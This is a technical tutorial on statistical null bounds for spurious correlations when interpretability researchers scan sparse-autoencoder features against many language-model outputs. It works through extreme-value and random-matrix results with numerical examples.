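# Random-matrix null bounds for spurious correlations between many interpretable features and many model outputs

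## Scanning many features against many outputs

A null bound for spurious correlations is an estimate of the largest correlation that sampling noise alone will produce when a researcher compares many variables with many others. Every finite data set has accidental correlations, and the largest grows with the number of comparisons. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally, now make millions of these comparisons. They look for correlations between thousands of quantities inside a language model and measurements of the model's behaviour.

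The mathematics for judging the results comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest of many random numbers, and random matrix theory, which describes large tables of random numbers. Both originated outside AI. In *Large dimension forecasting models and random singular value spectra*, Bouchaud, Laloux and colleagues (2008) applied random matrix theory to an economic version of the same problem. They looked for links between 76 macroeconomic indicators and 34 measures of US inflation, with only 265 months of data.

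### Sparse autoencoders and their features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its layers, represents every token by a vector of numbers, called activations. The individual coordinates of that vector, called neurons, are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over a combination of neurons.

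A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector f(x), most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from those entries:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here the W's are matrices and the b's vectors that training adjusts, and σ is a function that sets negative or small values to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on either the sum or the number of the non-zero entries of f(x). Because only a few of these entries, called latents, can be non-zero for any one token, each tends to specialize. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 3 language models, with widths from about 16,000 to about a million latents and a target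 of 10 to 150 non-zero latents per token. At a width of 16,384 and a target of 100, about 0.6% of the latents are active on a typical token.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Sparse autoencoders often come close to this. Early ones yielded latents with plain meanings such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers". Since nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of latents by hand, researchers usually show a second language model some texts on which a latent is high and some on which it is low, and ask for the concept that separates them. The resulting label is a guess, which they can test on further texts. McDougall and colleagues prefer the word "latent" because "feature" also names the concepts that the network is supposed to represent, which may not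 match the latents. The distinction hardly matters for the statistics, because a feature is a number computed from the activations for each observation, and noise produces the same correlations whether or not the feature's label is right.

### Outputs, and who scans for them

An output is any quantity measured on the model's behaviour. It may be a logit, the raw score a language model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. It may also be a correctness score (1 for right, 0 for wrong) or a refusal label (whether the model declined a request).

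A scan computes the correlation of every feature with every output and keeps the largest. Peng and colleagues argue that this is useful because the researcher need not know beforehand which concept to look for. The autoencoder supplies a long list of candidates, and the scan selects those that predict the target. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) report in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that practitioners commonly rank latents this way and then intervene on the top-ranked ones, either by adding a latent's direction to the activations (steering) or by setting the latent to zero (ablation).

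In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features associated with wrong answers. They ran two Gemma 3 models on eight multiple-choice data sets, 1,472,694 prompts in all, and correlated each feature with six outputs: the logit of the correct answer, the logit of the strongest wrong answer, the margin between the two, the probabilities of those two answers, and the entropy of the answer probabilities, which is high when probability is spread evenly across the answers. With a dictionary of 16,384 latents, this gives about 98,000 correlations for each combination of data set, model, layer, response format and token position. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) likewise rank features by their correlation with task success to choose which ones to steer.

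Some studies rank features by scores other than correlation. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) draws on dictionaries of 16,384 to 131,072 features and keeps the 300 whose activations show the strongest contrast for refusal. The simplest contrast, the difference between a feature's mean on refused prompts and its mean on answered ones, is a rescaled correlation. If a share p of the prompts ends in refusal, the correlation equals that difference divided by the feature's standard deviation, times √(p(1 − p)). Noise therefore affects the largest standardized difference in the same way as the largest correlation.

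*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) searches a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the single best one for each of a range of classification tasks. Some of the selected latents fit their task. For example, the best latent for telling whether a historical figure was male was one for references to female individuals. Others appeared unrelated to the meaning of their data set. Such a latent may have been selected by chance in that sample, or it may be a real predictor with a wrong label. We can't tell which from its description, so we need to know how strong an association chance alone can produce.

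### The data matrices and the size of noise

Suppose a researcher runs a language model over T = 100,000 tokens of text, records N = 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features at one layer, and records M = 1,000 outputs, say the logits of 1,000 common words. Each token is one observation. The features form a matrix X with T rows and N columns, the outputs a matrix Y with T rows and M columns, and row t of both matrices belongs to the same token. (When the output belongs to a whole prompt, as correctness does, the prompt is the observation, and the researcher first has to reduce each feature to one number per prompt. Nourbakhsh and colleagues take its maximum over a stretch of tokens.)

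The next step is to standardize every column: subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that it has mean 0 and variance 1. The Pearson correlation between feature a and output b is then an average of products,

r(a,b) = (1/T) Σₜ X(t,a) · Y(t,b).

The Pearson correlation between a feature and an output lies between −1 and 1, and its square is the share of the output's variance that a linear fit on the feature explains. It detects only linear association, so an output that depends on the square of a symmetrically distributed feature can have zero correlation with that feature.

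If a feature and an output are unrelated, each product in the sum has mean 0 and variance 1. The sum of T independent products has standard deviation √T, so dividing by T gives a correlation with standard deviation 1/√T. For 100,000 tokens that is only 0.0032, but the scan computes 16,384 × 1,000, or about 16.4 million, correlations. Even if no feature were related to any output, a conventional test at the 5% level would flag about 819,000 pairs with correlations beyond ±0.0062.

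### The independence null and the Gaussian model

The independence null is the hypothesis that a token's features are statistically independent of its outputs, so that every observed correlation between a feature and an output is sampling noise. The features may still be related to one another, and so may the outputs. Few people would believe this hypothesis of a whole trained network, which computes its outputs from the activations that the features describe. It is still useful as a baseline, because a correlation no larger than the null would produce is no evidence of a link.

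Calculating a numerical bound under the null requires a model of the noise. The simplest is the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) Gaussian model, in which every entry of X and Y is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This is a much stronger assumption than independence between features and outputs, because it also rules out dependence between tokens, correlation among the features or among the outputs, and non-Gaussian values. A feature that is zero on 99% of tokens violates this model, as do neighbouring tokens from the same document. Features can therefore be independent of the outputs and still produce sample correlations above a bound derived from the Gaussian model.

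### Singular values, whitening and canonical correlation

Some scans test weighted sums of features as well as single feature-output pairs. For example, suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and an output y₁ has a correlation of 0.3 with x₁ and 0 with x₂. All variables are standardized, and there is enough data to make noise negligible. In a scan of single pairs, the highest feature-output correlation is 0.3, and x₂ appears useless.

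Whitening means replacing a set of variables by combinations of them that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. For these features the sum and the difference will do, once rescaled:

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√3.6 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√0.4.

The output's correlation is 0.158 with u and 0.474 with v. Because u and v are uncorrelated, the best combination of the two has a correlation of √(0.158² + 0.474²) = 0.5 with the output. This combination is proportional to x₁ − 0.8x₂. Subtracting 0.8x₂ removes the part of x₁ that it shares with x₂, which is uncorrelated with the output.

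Suppose we add a second output, y₂, that is uncorrelated with y₁ but has the same correlations with the two features. The outputs need no whitening, and the table of correlations between outputs and whitened features has two identical rows, (0.158, 0.474). To find the table's largest singular value, we give each row and each column a weight, with the squared row weights summing to 1 and the squared column weights also summing to 1. We then multiply each entry by its row weight and its column weight, and add up the products. The largest singular value is the largest total that any choice of weights can produce, here 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. The next singular value is the largest total when the row weights and the column weights must each be at right angles to those in the first set. Here it is zero because the second row repeats the first.

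With whitened variables, that total is a correlation. A weighted sum of uncorrelated, unit-variance variables has variance 1 when its squared weights sum to 1, so the top singular value is the largest possible correlation between a weighted sum of features and a weighted sum of outputs. This is the first canonical correlation, and the remaining singular values are the others in decreasing order. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024) point out in *Canonical Correlation Analysis* that with a single feature and a single output, the canonical correlation is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation.

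They also show that canonical correlations depend only on the two spaces of possible combinations, so replacing x₁ and x₂ with any two other variables from which they can be recovered doesn't change the result. Bykhovskaya and Gorin start from two independent Gaussian data sets whose variables may be correlated within each set in any non-degenerate way, and whitening removes that internal correlation. The null for canonical correlations therefore doesn't require features to be uncorrelated with one another, though the other Gaussian assumptions still apply. The null for the best single pair still requires uncorrelated features.

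### Three questions for the same data

In the small example the best pair gave 0.3, the best combination of features for one output gave 0.5, and the best combinations on both sides gave 0.71. Those differences came from real relationships. Under the independence null the three answers also differ, and by far more, because a researcher who fits weights to the data fits them to its accidents as well. Thousands of chance correlations, each of size 0.003 or so, add up when the weights all line up with them. For the running example the formulas in Bouchaud and colleagues give these levels under pure noise:

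| Question | Weights fitted | Correlation from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Which single feature and single output correlate most? | none | about 0.018 |
| How well can all features together match one output, chosen in advance? | 16,384 | about 0.40 |
| Which combination of features best matches which combination of outputs? | 16,384 + 1,000 | about 0.49 |

The pair bound, 0.018, is the largest correlation to expect among 16.4 million unrelated pairs. The noise band is the range of singular values that noise alone produces when the matrices are large, and its upper edge is 0.49.

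The significance of a correlation therefore depends on how it was computed. A correlation of 0.40 between one feature and one output would be about 22 times the pair bound and almost certainly not due to chance. But the same correlation between an output and its fit from a regression on all 16,384 features would be no evidence of a relationship, because unrelated features would also "explain" 16% of the output's variance.

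These levels apply to the observations the researcher used for choosing or fitting. Once the weights are fixed, the noise on fresh independent observations falls to one over the square root of their number. Nourbakhsh and colleagues fitted regressions on up to 1,000 features per setting and scored them on prompts from held-out questions. The median correlation between prediction and outcome at the final prompt token was 0.357 for the margin and 0.541 for the entropy. Because these correlations were measured on held-out data, they should not be compared with the 0.40 in the table.

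Without fresh data to test a regression on, a good fit is stronger evidence when there are more observations per feature. The running example has about six tokens per feature. If it had only one, and no feature were redundant, a regression would fit any output exactly, even a column of random numbers.

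## The largest correlation among unrelated pairs

The pair bound for the running example, 0.018, depends on the distribution of a single chance correlation and the number of correlations in the scan. The Gaussian model gives the distribution exactly, and the bound then follows from the number of correlations.

### The exact distribution of one chance correlation

Each feature or output is a vector of T values, one for each token. Subtracting the vector's mean from every value makes it orthogonal to (1, 1, …, 1), which leaves T − 1 dimensions. Dividing the centered vector by its norm puts it on the unit sphere in those dimensions. The Pearson correlation between a feature and an output is the cosine of the angle between the resulting vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal.

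A column of independent Gaussian values has no preferred direction, so the tip of a Gaussian feature's arrow is equally likely to land anywhere on the sphere. Now hold the output's arrow still and turn the coordinate system until the first axis runs along it. The correlation is then the first coordinate of a random point on the sphere. To generate such a point, draw T − 1 independent standard normal numbers g₁, g₂, … and divide each by the length of the whole list. The squared correlation is therefore

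r² = g₁² / (g₁² + g₂² + … + g²_(T−1)).

A ratio of this kind follows a Beta distribution, here with parameters 1/2 and (T − 2)/2. Its mean is 1/(T − 1), which explains why chance correlations have a typical size of 1/√T. Dividing r² by 1 − r² leaves g₁² over the sum of the other T − 2 squares, and it follows that

t = r√(T − 2) / √(1 − r²)

has Student's t distribution with T − 2 degrees of freedom. Any statistics package can compute its tail probabilities.

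*Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (Cai and Jiang, 2011) gives the same law as a density for r, proportional to (1 − r²)^((T−4)/2). With four observations the exponent is zero, so every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely and an unrelated pair has a one in ten chance of a correlation beyond ±0.9. As T grows, the density narrows around zero and the distribution of r√T approaches a standard normal. At 100,000 tokens the normal approximation is accurate to within 1% even for the very small tail probabilities that matter in a scan.

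### From one pair to 16.4 million

Let P = NM be the number of pairs. If an unrelated pair has probability p(c) of a correlation beyond ±c, the expected number of such pairs in the scan is P × p(c). Expected values add whether or not the pairs are independent of one another, so this count needs no further assumption. For the running example it gives:

| Threshold c | Expected number of unrelated pairs beyond ±c |
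|---|---|
| 0.0100 | about 26,000 |
| 0.0125 | about 1,270 |
| 0.0150 | about 35 |
| 0.0171 | about 1 |
| 0.0182 | 0.14 |
| 0.0200 | 0.004 |

Halving the threshold from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the expected number of false discoveries from practically zero to 26,000, so a threshold slightly too low is much worse than one slightly too high. Hero and Rajaratnam (2011), in *Large Scale Correlation Screening*, call this abrupt rise a phase transition. They study it for correlations within one set of variables and between two sets, the case that applies to features and outputs.

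A simple formula locates the transition. For large z, a standard normal variable lies beyond ±z with probability of about √(2/π) · e^(−z²/2) / z. The exponential changes far faster than the rest, so we drop the other factors and look for the z at which P · e^(−z²/2) equals 1. The solution is z = √(2 ln P). Since r is roughly z/√T, the largest chance correlation is approximately

r_max ≈ √(2 ln P / T).

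In the running example, ln P is 16.61, z is 5.76 and r_max is 0.0182. Bouchaud and colleagues illustrate the formula with 25 inputs, 25 outputs and 200 observations, for which it gives 0.25. A correlation of that size would look respectable in many fields, but here it is about the largest expected by chance among 625 unrelated pairs.

For the 2,584 pairs in Bouchaud and colleagues' inflation data, the formula gives a bound of 0.24. When they compared each month's price changes with the previous month's indicators, they found a cluster of correlations around 0.6 between oil prices and energy-related price indexes. These correlations are two and a half times the bound, so they are hard to attribute to chance. The researchers were less sure about the many smaller correlations that also lay outside the bell curve expected from noise. Some of the series contained extreme values from wars and financial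 crises, and two unrelated series that happen to jump in the same month can have a large correlation.

The formula depends very differently on the number of pairs and the number of observations:

| Pairs | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 | T = 100,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.0037 |
| 16.4 million | 0.182 | 0.058 | 0.018 | 0.0058 |
| 1.05 billion | 0.204 | 0.064 | 0.020 | 0.0064 |

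The last row replaces the dictionary of 16,384 latents with one of about a million. This gives 64 times as many pairs to test, but raises the bound by only 12%. Doubling the bound by adding pairs would take about 7 × 10²⁸ pairs. Quadrupling the number of tokens halves the bound. A very large dictionary is therefore not much of a problem if the text sample is also large, but a small sample is a problem even with a modest dictionary.

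### How far the maximum varies

The formula √(2 ln P / T) gives one number, but the largest chance correlation varies from one noise data set to the next. The formula also somewhat overstates the typical maximum because its derivation drops a factor. The expected number of unrelated pairs with a correlation above 0.0182 is 0.14 rather than 1.

Jiang (2004), in *The Asymptotic Distributions of the Largest Entries of Sample Correlation Matrices*, found the limiting distribution. Jiang's theorem concerns the largest correlation within a single set of p independent variables, of which there are about p²/2 pairs. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, give the corresponding limit for the largest of many independent squared normal variables. In terms of the number of pairs P, it reads

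Prob(T · r²_max − 2 ln P + ln ln P ≤ x) → exp(−e^(−x/2) / √π).

Substituting P = p²/2 recovers Jiang's result, including the constants. The curve on the right is a Gumbel distribution, a standard law for the maximum of many random quantities. Its upper tail is longer than its lower tail.

This limit adds two things to the simple formula. The term ln ln P lowers the centre: in the running example it subtracts 2.8 from 2 ln P = 33.2, and the median of the largest correlation comes out at 0.0173. The limit also gives the spread. In 90% of pure-noise scans the largest correlation would fall between 0.0165 and 0.0188. To keep the chance of any false discovery at α, the threshold on r² should be

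(1/T) · [2 ln P − ln ln P − ln π − 2 ln ln(1/(1 − α))].

For α = 5% this gives a correlation of 0.0188. The exact t distribution gives 0.0187 if we allow each pair a false-positive probability of 0.05/P (the Bonferroni correction). Correcting for 16.4 million tests therefore raises the threshold by only a factor of three from the single-test value of 0.0062.

The scan's correlations come from only 17,384 columns, and each feature appears in 1,000 correlations, so it isn't obvious that P should be the full number of pairs. But Cai and Jiang prove that under the Gaussian model any two correlations are independent, even if they share a variable. If we hold the shared variable's arrow fixed, the other two arrows still point in independent random directions, and neither correlation's distribution depends on where the fixed arrow points. The whole table is not jointly independent, because three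 or more correlations can constrain one another.

Pairwise independence is enough for the Chen–Stein method, which appears in both Jiang's paper and Cai and Jiang's. The method compares the number of correlations beyond a threshold with a Poisson distribution, the usual law for counts of rare independent events. If the expected count is λ, the chance that no correlation exceeds the threshold is approximately e^(−λ). The method also bounds the error in this approximation, and the bound depends on how many pairs share a column. In the running example, the error is at most about 0.002 at the threshold where λ = 1, so treating the scan as 16.4 million independent tests is nearly exact as long as the Gaussian model holds. This result fails when features are correlated with one another. Fan and colleagues handle that case with a bootstrap, a simulation based on the data's own correlations.

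Jiang's theorem requires independent, identically distributed values with finite moments up to slightly beyond the 30th, and a number of variables that grows in proportion to the number of observations. The data need not be Gaussian. *Asymptotic Distributions of Largest Pearson Correlation Coefficients under Dependent Structures* (Jiang and Pham, 2023) recounts how later work reduced the moment condition to the 6th and allowed the number of variables to grow faster. Limit theorems do not guarantee accuracy at any particular T, and convergence can be slow for features that are zero on most tokens.

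### Scans with few observations

When each observation is a whole prompt, T may be only a hundred or so, and the normal approximation is inaccurate in the tail. Under the exact law, the chance of a correlation beyond r falls roughly as (1 − r²)^((T−2)/2), while the normal approximation gives e^(−Tr²/2). The two are nearly equal for small r, but for T = 108 and r = 0.465 the first is about 2.5 in a million and the second about 8.6 in a million.

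Setting P · (1 − r²)^((T−2)/2) equal to 1 gives a formula for the largest correlation that works at any sample size:

r_max ≈ √(1 − P^(−2/(T−2))).

Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derives a formula for the largest correlation between one response and many unrelated variables. When ln P is small compared with T, the formula reduces to √(2 ln P / T).

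Suppose a researcher has 108 prompts and tests 400,000 pairs. We can compare the two formulas with the exact t distribution, taking from the latter the correlation beyond which we expect one unrelated pair:

| Method | Correlation | Chance that noise produces a larger one |
|---|---|---|
| √(2 ln P / T) | 0.489 | 3% |
| √(1 − P^(−2/(T−2))) | 0.465 | 15% |
| Exact t distribution, one pair expected beyond | 0.435 | 63% |

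The last column treats the pairs as independent. Both formulas overstate the median of the maximum, which is 0.44. They leave out the same slowly varying factor as before, and the first also uses the wrong tail. A researcher who wants a 5% chance of a false discovery should take the threshold from the t distribution, which gives 0.482. The cruder formula is closer to that value, but only because its error raises the threshold. In the running example, the same formula gives a 13% chance of a false discovery.

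Cai and Jiang showed that the simple form of the Gumbel limit holds only if the logarithm of the number of variables grows more slowly than the square root of the number of observations. In practice, (ln P)²/T should be much smaller than 1. This ratio is 0.003 in the running example and 1.5 for the 108 prompts, so the simple limit is safe for the first and unreliable for the second.

With still fewer observations, √(2 ln P / T) can exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation. For ten prompts and 400,000 pairs it gives 1.6, while the formula for small T gives 0.98. Zhang's geometric explanation uses the 2^T orthants of T-dimensional space, the regions in which every coordinate keeps a fixed sign (in two dimensions, the four quadrants). If the number of arrows grows faster than exponentially in T, they cover the sphere so densely that every possible output has a feature pointing almost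 the same way. If it grows more slowly, most orthants stay empty and a new arrow can be nearly at right angles to all the others. Between these extremes, when (ln P)/T approaches a constant β, the largest correlation approaches √(1 − e^(−2β)).

Such cases are common outside AI. Fan and colleagues analyse gene-expression data from 90 people and 47,292 probes (each measuring one gene's activity), taking one gene as the response. For data of this size, Zhang's formula gives 0.47 for the largest correlation with an unrelated response. Hero and Rajaratnam calculate the correlation threshold below which false discoveries start to multiply among 500 unrelated variables. It is 0.19 with 550 observations, 0.41 with 100 and 0.96 with ten, a level that hardly any real correlation could exceed.

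### Outputs with any distribution

Many outputs are far from Gaussian. A correctness score takes only two values, and the entropy of a model's answers can cluster near zero. Zhang proves that the largest correlation follows the same law whatever the output's distribution, provided the features are independent Gaussian variables and are independent of the output. The result holds for any T of at least 3 and becomes more accurate as the number of features grows.

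The reason is that only the feature's arrow was random in the derivation of the exact law. The output's arrow was fixed, and its direction did not matter because a uniformly random arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. An output that is 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest therefore gives the same result as any other. For any fixed output, the N features give N independent draws from the same Beta distribution. Since this is true for every possible output, it also holds when the output is random, even if the output's values on different tokens are not independent.

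Zhang's theorem covers one output at a time. With M outputs, each pair still has the exact null distribution, so the expected counts in the running example still hold. The probability that at least one pair exceeds a threshold is at most the expected number of pairs that do. A threshold with an expected count of 0.05 therefore keeps the chance of a false discovery at or below 5% for any collection of outputs. If several outputs are nearly copies of one another, there are fewer separate chances for a large correlation, so the threshold is stricter than necessary.

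Zhang also considers the reverse case, in which the output is Gaussian and the features can have any distribution, but proves only that the largest correlation is unlikely to exceed √(1 − N^(−2/(T−2))). It may be much smaller, because the features could all be copies of a single one.

The theorem therefore requires only one side of the scan to be Gaussian, and it can be either side. This helps when the output is roughly Gaussian, as some logits may be, because the theorem then applies however sparse the features are. Zhang adds that a researcher can often make an output Gaussian by ranking its values and replacing each rank with the matching quantile of a normal distribution, though this can't help with an output that has only two values. Correlating a rarely active latent with a refusal label satisfies neither version of the theorem. A column of independent, identically distributed values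 is equally likely to point in every direction only if the values are Gaussian, whereas the latent is zero on most tokens, so its arrow lies close to a few of the coordinate axes.

### Why the noise band is a loose ceiling for single pairs

Random matrix theory is the usual tool for separating signal from noise in large correlation matrices. Its best-known result for this purpose, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, gives the range of eigenvalues that noise produces in the correlation matrix of one set of variables. Bouchaud and colleagues extended it to the rectangular table of correlations between two sets. The upper edge of their noise band applies to the singular values of the whole table, so the largest correlation among single pairs needs a separate threshold.

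The largest singular value is a valid but very loose upper bound on every entry. It is the largest weighted total of the entries over all choices of row and column weights. One choice gives weight 1 to a single row and a single column and weight 0 to all the others, which makes the total equal to the entry where they cross, so no entry can exceed the largest singular value. In the running example, the upper edge is 0.49 with whitened variables, about 27 times the pair bound, and about 0.51 without whitening.

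The gap arises because each singular value combines many small correlations. In any table, the squared entries and the squared singular values have the same sum. Here the 16.4 million entries have an average square of 1/100,000, so the sum is about 164. There are at most 1,000 singular values, one for each output, so their average square is about 0.164, and the square root of that is 0.40. A typical singular value is therefore more than 20 times as large as the largest entry, even though the features and outputs are unrelated.

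A researcher who used the upper edge, 0.49, as the threshold for single pairs would make practically no false discoveries, but would also miss almost all real correlations. For example, a correlation of 0.05 between a latent and a logit is far larger than any that chance would produce among 16.4 million unrelated Gaussian pairs, yet it is only about a tenth of that threshold.

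## The largest correlation between combinations of features and outputs

A link between a model's features and its behaviour may involve hundreds of features, each too weakly correlated with any single output to pass the pair bound. A researcher can still find such a link by fitting weights for the features and the outputs and correlating the two weighted sums. The noise level is then much higher and depends on two ratios, n = N/T (features per token) and m = M/T (outputs per token). In the running example, n is 0.164 and m is 0.01.

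### The Marchenko–Pastur law for one set of variables

The calculation builds on an older result about a single set of variables. The correlations among the features form an N × N matrix, XᵀX/T. Each of its eigenvalues is the sample variance of a weighted sum of features whose squared weights sum to 1, and the largest eigenvalue is the largest sample variance that any such sum can have. If the features are truly uncorrelated, every such sum has a true variance of 1, but in a finite sample, noise makes the sample variance larger than 1 for some weights and smaller for others.

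In 1967 the mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how far the eigenvalues spread. As N and T grow with their ratio n fixed, the eigenvalues fill the interval between

λ₋ = (1 − √n)² and λ₊ = (1 + √n)²

with density √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πnλ). For the 16,384 features of the running example, the interval runs from 0.35 to 1.97. Some weighted sum of these unrelated features therefore has almost twice the variance it should have, and another has about a third of it. For the 1,000 outputs, with 100 tokens each, the interval is only 0.81 to 1.21. If there are more features than tokens, N − T of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because T tokens cannot vary in more than T directions.

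Bouchaud and Potters (2009) point out in *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* that the law holds for any independent, identically distributed values with a finite variance, not just Gaussian ones.

The law provides a null for correlations among the features. Latents that tend to fire on the same tokens raise the largest eigenvalues, so an eigenvalue of 5 in the running example would be clear evidence that some features are correlated with each other. Because XᵀX does not include the outputs, its eigenvalues give no evidence of a link between the features and the model's behaviour, and testing for one requires a separate null.

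### Whitened data as two random subspaces

Bouchaud and colleagues derive that null for whitened data. They whiten each set with its sample correlations, which makes the variables within each set exactly uncorrelated in the sample. As in the derivation of the pair bound, each whitened variable is an arrow in a space with one dimension per token. We scale every arrow to length 1. The N arrows of the whitened features, X̂, are at right angles to one another, and so are the M arrows of the whitened outputs, Ŷ.

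The table of correlations between the two whitened sets is G = X̂ᵀŶ, and its singular values are the sample canonical correlations. Their squares are the eigenvalues of

GGᵀ = X̂ᵀŶŶᵀX̂.

Moving the first factor of a matrix product to the end leaves the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged. We can therefore instead study the T × T matrix ŶŶᵀX̂X̂ᵀ, the product of two simple matrices, P_Y = ŶŶᵀ and P_X = X̂X̂ᵀ.

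P_X is a projection that takes any column of T numbers and returns the fitted values from a regression of that column on all the features. It leaves a weighted sum of features unchanged and turns a column at right angles to every feature into zero. P_X therefore has N eigenvalues equal to 1 and T − N equal to 0, whatever the features are. P_Y does the same for the outputs and has M eigenvalues equal to 1.

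The features span a subspace of 16,384 dimensions and the outputs span a subspace of 1,000 dimensions, both within a space of 100,000 dimensions. The first canonical correlation is the cosine of the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. We need to know how small this angle is when the two subspaces are unrelated.

### Multiplying the two projections

The eigenvalues of a product of two matrices generally depend on both the eigenvalues of each matrix and how their eigenvectors are oriented relative to each other. Free probability, a theory of large random matrices, covers the case in which the two sets of eigenvectors differ by a random rotation. Mathematicians call such matrices free, and their eigenvalues alone determine those of the product. P_X and P_Y are free in the large-matrix limit if the features and outputs are independent Gaussian data.

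To state the multiplication rule, take a T × T matrix with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_T, none of them negative, and a number z above the largest. Define

t(z) = (1/T) Σᵢ λᵢ / (z − λᵢ).

This function encodes the whole set of eigenvalues. Since t falls steadily as z rises, we can also turn the function around and write z as a function of t. For free matrices A and B, the rule is then

z_AB(t) = z_A(t) · z_B(t) · t/(1 + t).

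Bouchaud and colleagues express the same rule using what they call the Σ-transform, (1 + t)/(t · z(t)). The Σ-transform of AB is the Σ-transform of A times that of B.

For P_X, a share n of the eigenvalues equals 1 and the rest are 0, so t = n/(z − 1), which gives z = (n + t)/t. For P_Y it is (m + t)/t. The rule gives, for the product,

z(t) = (n + t)(m + t) / (t(1 + t)).

The upper edge of the band is the smallest value of z(t) for positive t. As z comes down from a large value towards the edge, t rises more and more steeply, and at the edge its slope is infinite. The slope of z as a function of t is therefore zero there. Multiplying out the formula gives a quadratic equation in t,

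(1 − z)t² + (n + m − z)t + nm = 0.

Outside the band this equation has real solutions, and inside it has complex ones. The edges are the two values of z at which its discriminant, (n + m − z)² − 4nm(1 − z), is zero:

γ± = n + m − 2mn ± 2√(mn(1 − n)(1 − m)).

These are the edges for the squared canonical correlations. Between them, the imaginary part of t gives the density of the canonical correlations s themselves,

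ρ(s) = √((s² − γ₋)(γ₊ − s²)) / (πs(1 − s²)).

When n + m is below 1, the area under this curve is the smaller of n and m, because only min(N, M) of the product's T eigenvalues are non-zero.

The statistician Kenneth Wachter had derived this distribution in 1980 in work on discriminant analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of variables that best separate several groups of observations. Discriminant analysis is canonical correlation analysis with group labels as the outputs, so the same distribution applies to both. Bouchaud and colleagues checked their formula against simulated independent data sets of 760 and 350 variables with 2,650 observations and found excellent agreement.

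Taking square roots gives the edges for the canonical correlations in a form that is easier to use:

s± = |√(n(1 − m)) ± √(m(1 − n))|.

In the running example, the two terms are 0.403 and 0.091, so the band runs from 0.311 to 0.494. Every true canonical correlation is zero, but all 1,000 sample canonical correlations lie in this range, up to small fluctuations at the edges. A researcher might mistake this noise for a thousand separate links between the features and outputs.

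The derivation requires a random rotation between the two subspaces, and either subspace can be the random one. Gaussian outputs that are independent from token to token are enough, even if the outputs are correlated with one another. The features can then have any distribution and any correlations. Zhang's theorem for single pairs also requires only one side to be Gaussian.

### Overfitting as a special case

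When both ratios are small, the factors 1 − n and 1 − m are close to 1 and the upper edge is approximately √n + √m. In the running example this gives 0.505, slightly above the exact value of 0.49. Like the pair bound, the approximation falls as one over the square root of the number of tokens. The pair bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs, whereas the upper edge grows with the square root of the number of features. Quadrupling the dictionary from 16,384 latents would raise the pair bound by about 4% and the upper edge from 0.49 to 0.86.

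With a single output, m is practically zero and the band shrinks to the point √n. An unrelated output is a vector in a random direction. Each of its T coordinates has the same expected square, so projecting it onto N of the T dimensions keeps, on average, a share N/T of its squared length. This share is the proportion of variance that a regression explains, 0.164 in the running example. Its square root, 0.405, is the correlation between the output and its fit.

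This is ordinary overfitting, so the same weights do badly on new data. In the running example, the variance of the errors on the original tokens is 0.84 times the output's variance. On fresh tokens it is 1/(1 − n), or 1.20, times the output's variance, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Bouchaud and Potters describe the same effect in investment portfolios. If an investor chooses the weights of N stocks to minimize risk over T days, the risk measured on those days is 1 − N/T times the risk on later days. For 500 stocks and 2,500 days, the measured risk is 20% lower than the later risk.

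Fitting weights to the 1,000 outputs as well raises the correlation from 0.405 to 0.494. Geometrically, the angle between a fixed output and the features' subspace is about 66°, and choosing the best combination of outputs reduces it by about 6°.

### When features and outputs together outnumber the tokens

Two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space always share a line. More generally, subspaces of N and M dimensions in a T-dimensional space share at least N + M − T dimensions when that number is positive. If the features span one subspace and the outputs span the other, any nonzero vector in both is a weighted sum of features and also a weighted sum of outputs, so the correlation between the two sums is exactly 1.

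The formula has the same limit. As n + m approaches 1, the upper edge approaches 1 and the density concentrates just below it. Once n + m exceeds 1, a share n + m − 1 of the product's eigenvalues equals 1. With 17,000 prompts instead of 100,000 tokens, the running example would yield at least 384 perfect canonical correlations from noise. No threshold can separate these from real links, because a real link cannot produce a correlation above 1.

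The noise is already severe before that point. The following table varies only the number of tokens, with 16,384 features and 1,000 outputs throughout. The last column is the edge for the unwhitened matrix of correlations, whose singular values can exceed 1 because they are covariances.

| Tokens | All features, one output | Best whitened combinations | Unwhitened edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.82 |
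| 20,000 | 0.905 | 0.977 | 1.22 |
| 50,000 | 0.572 | 0.683 | 0.739 |
| 100,000 | 0.405 | 0.494 | 0.514 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.128 | 0.159 | 0.160 |

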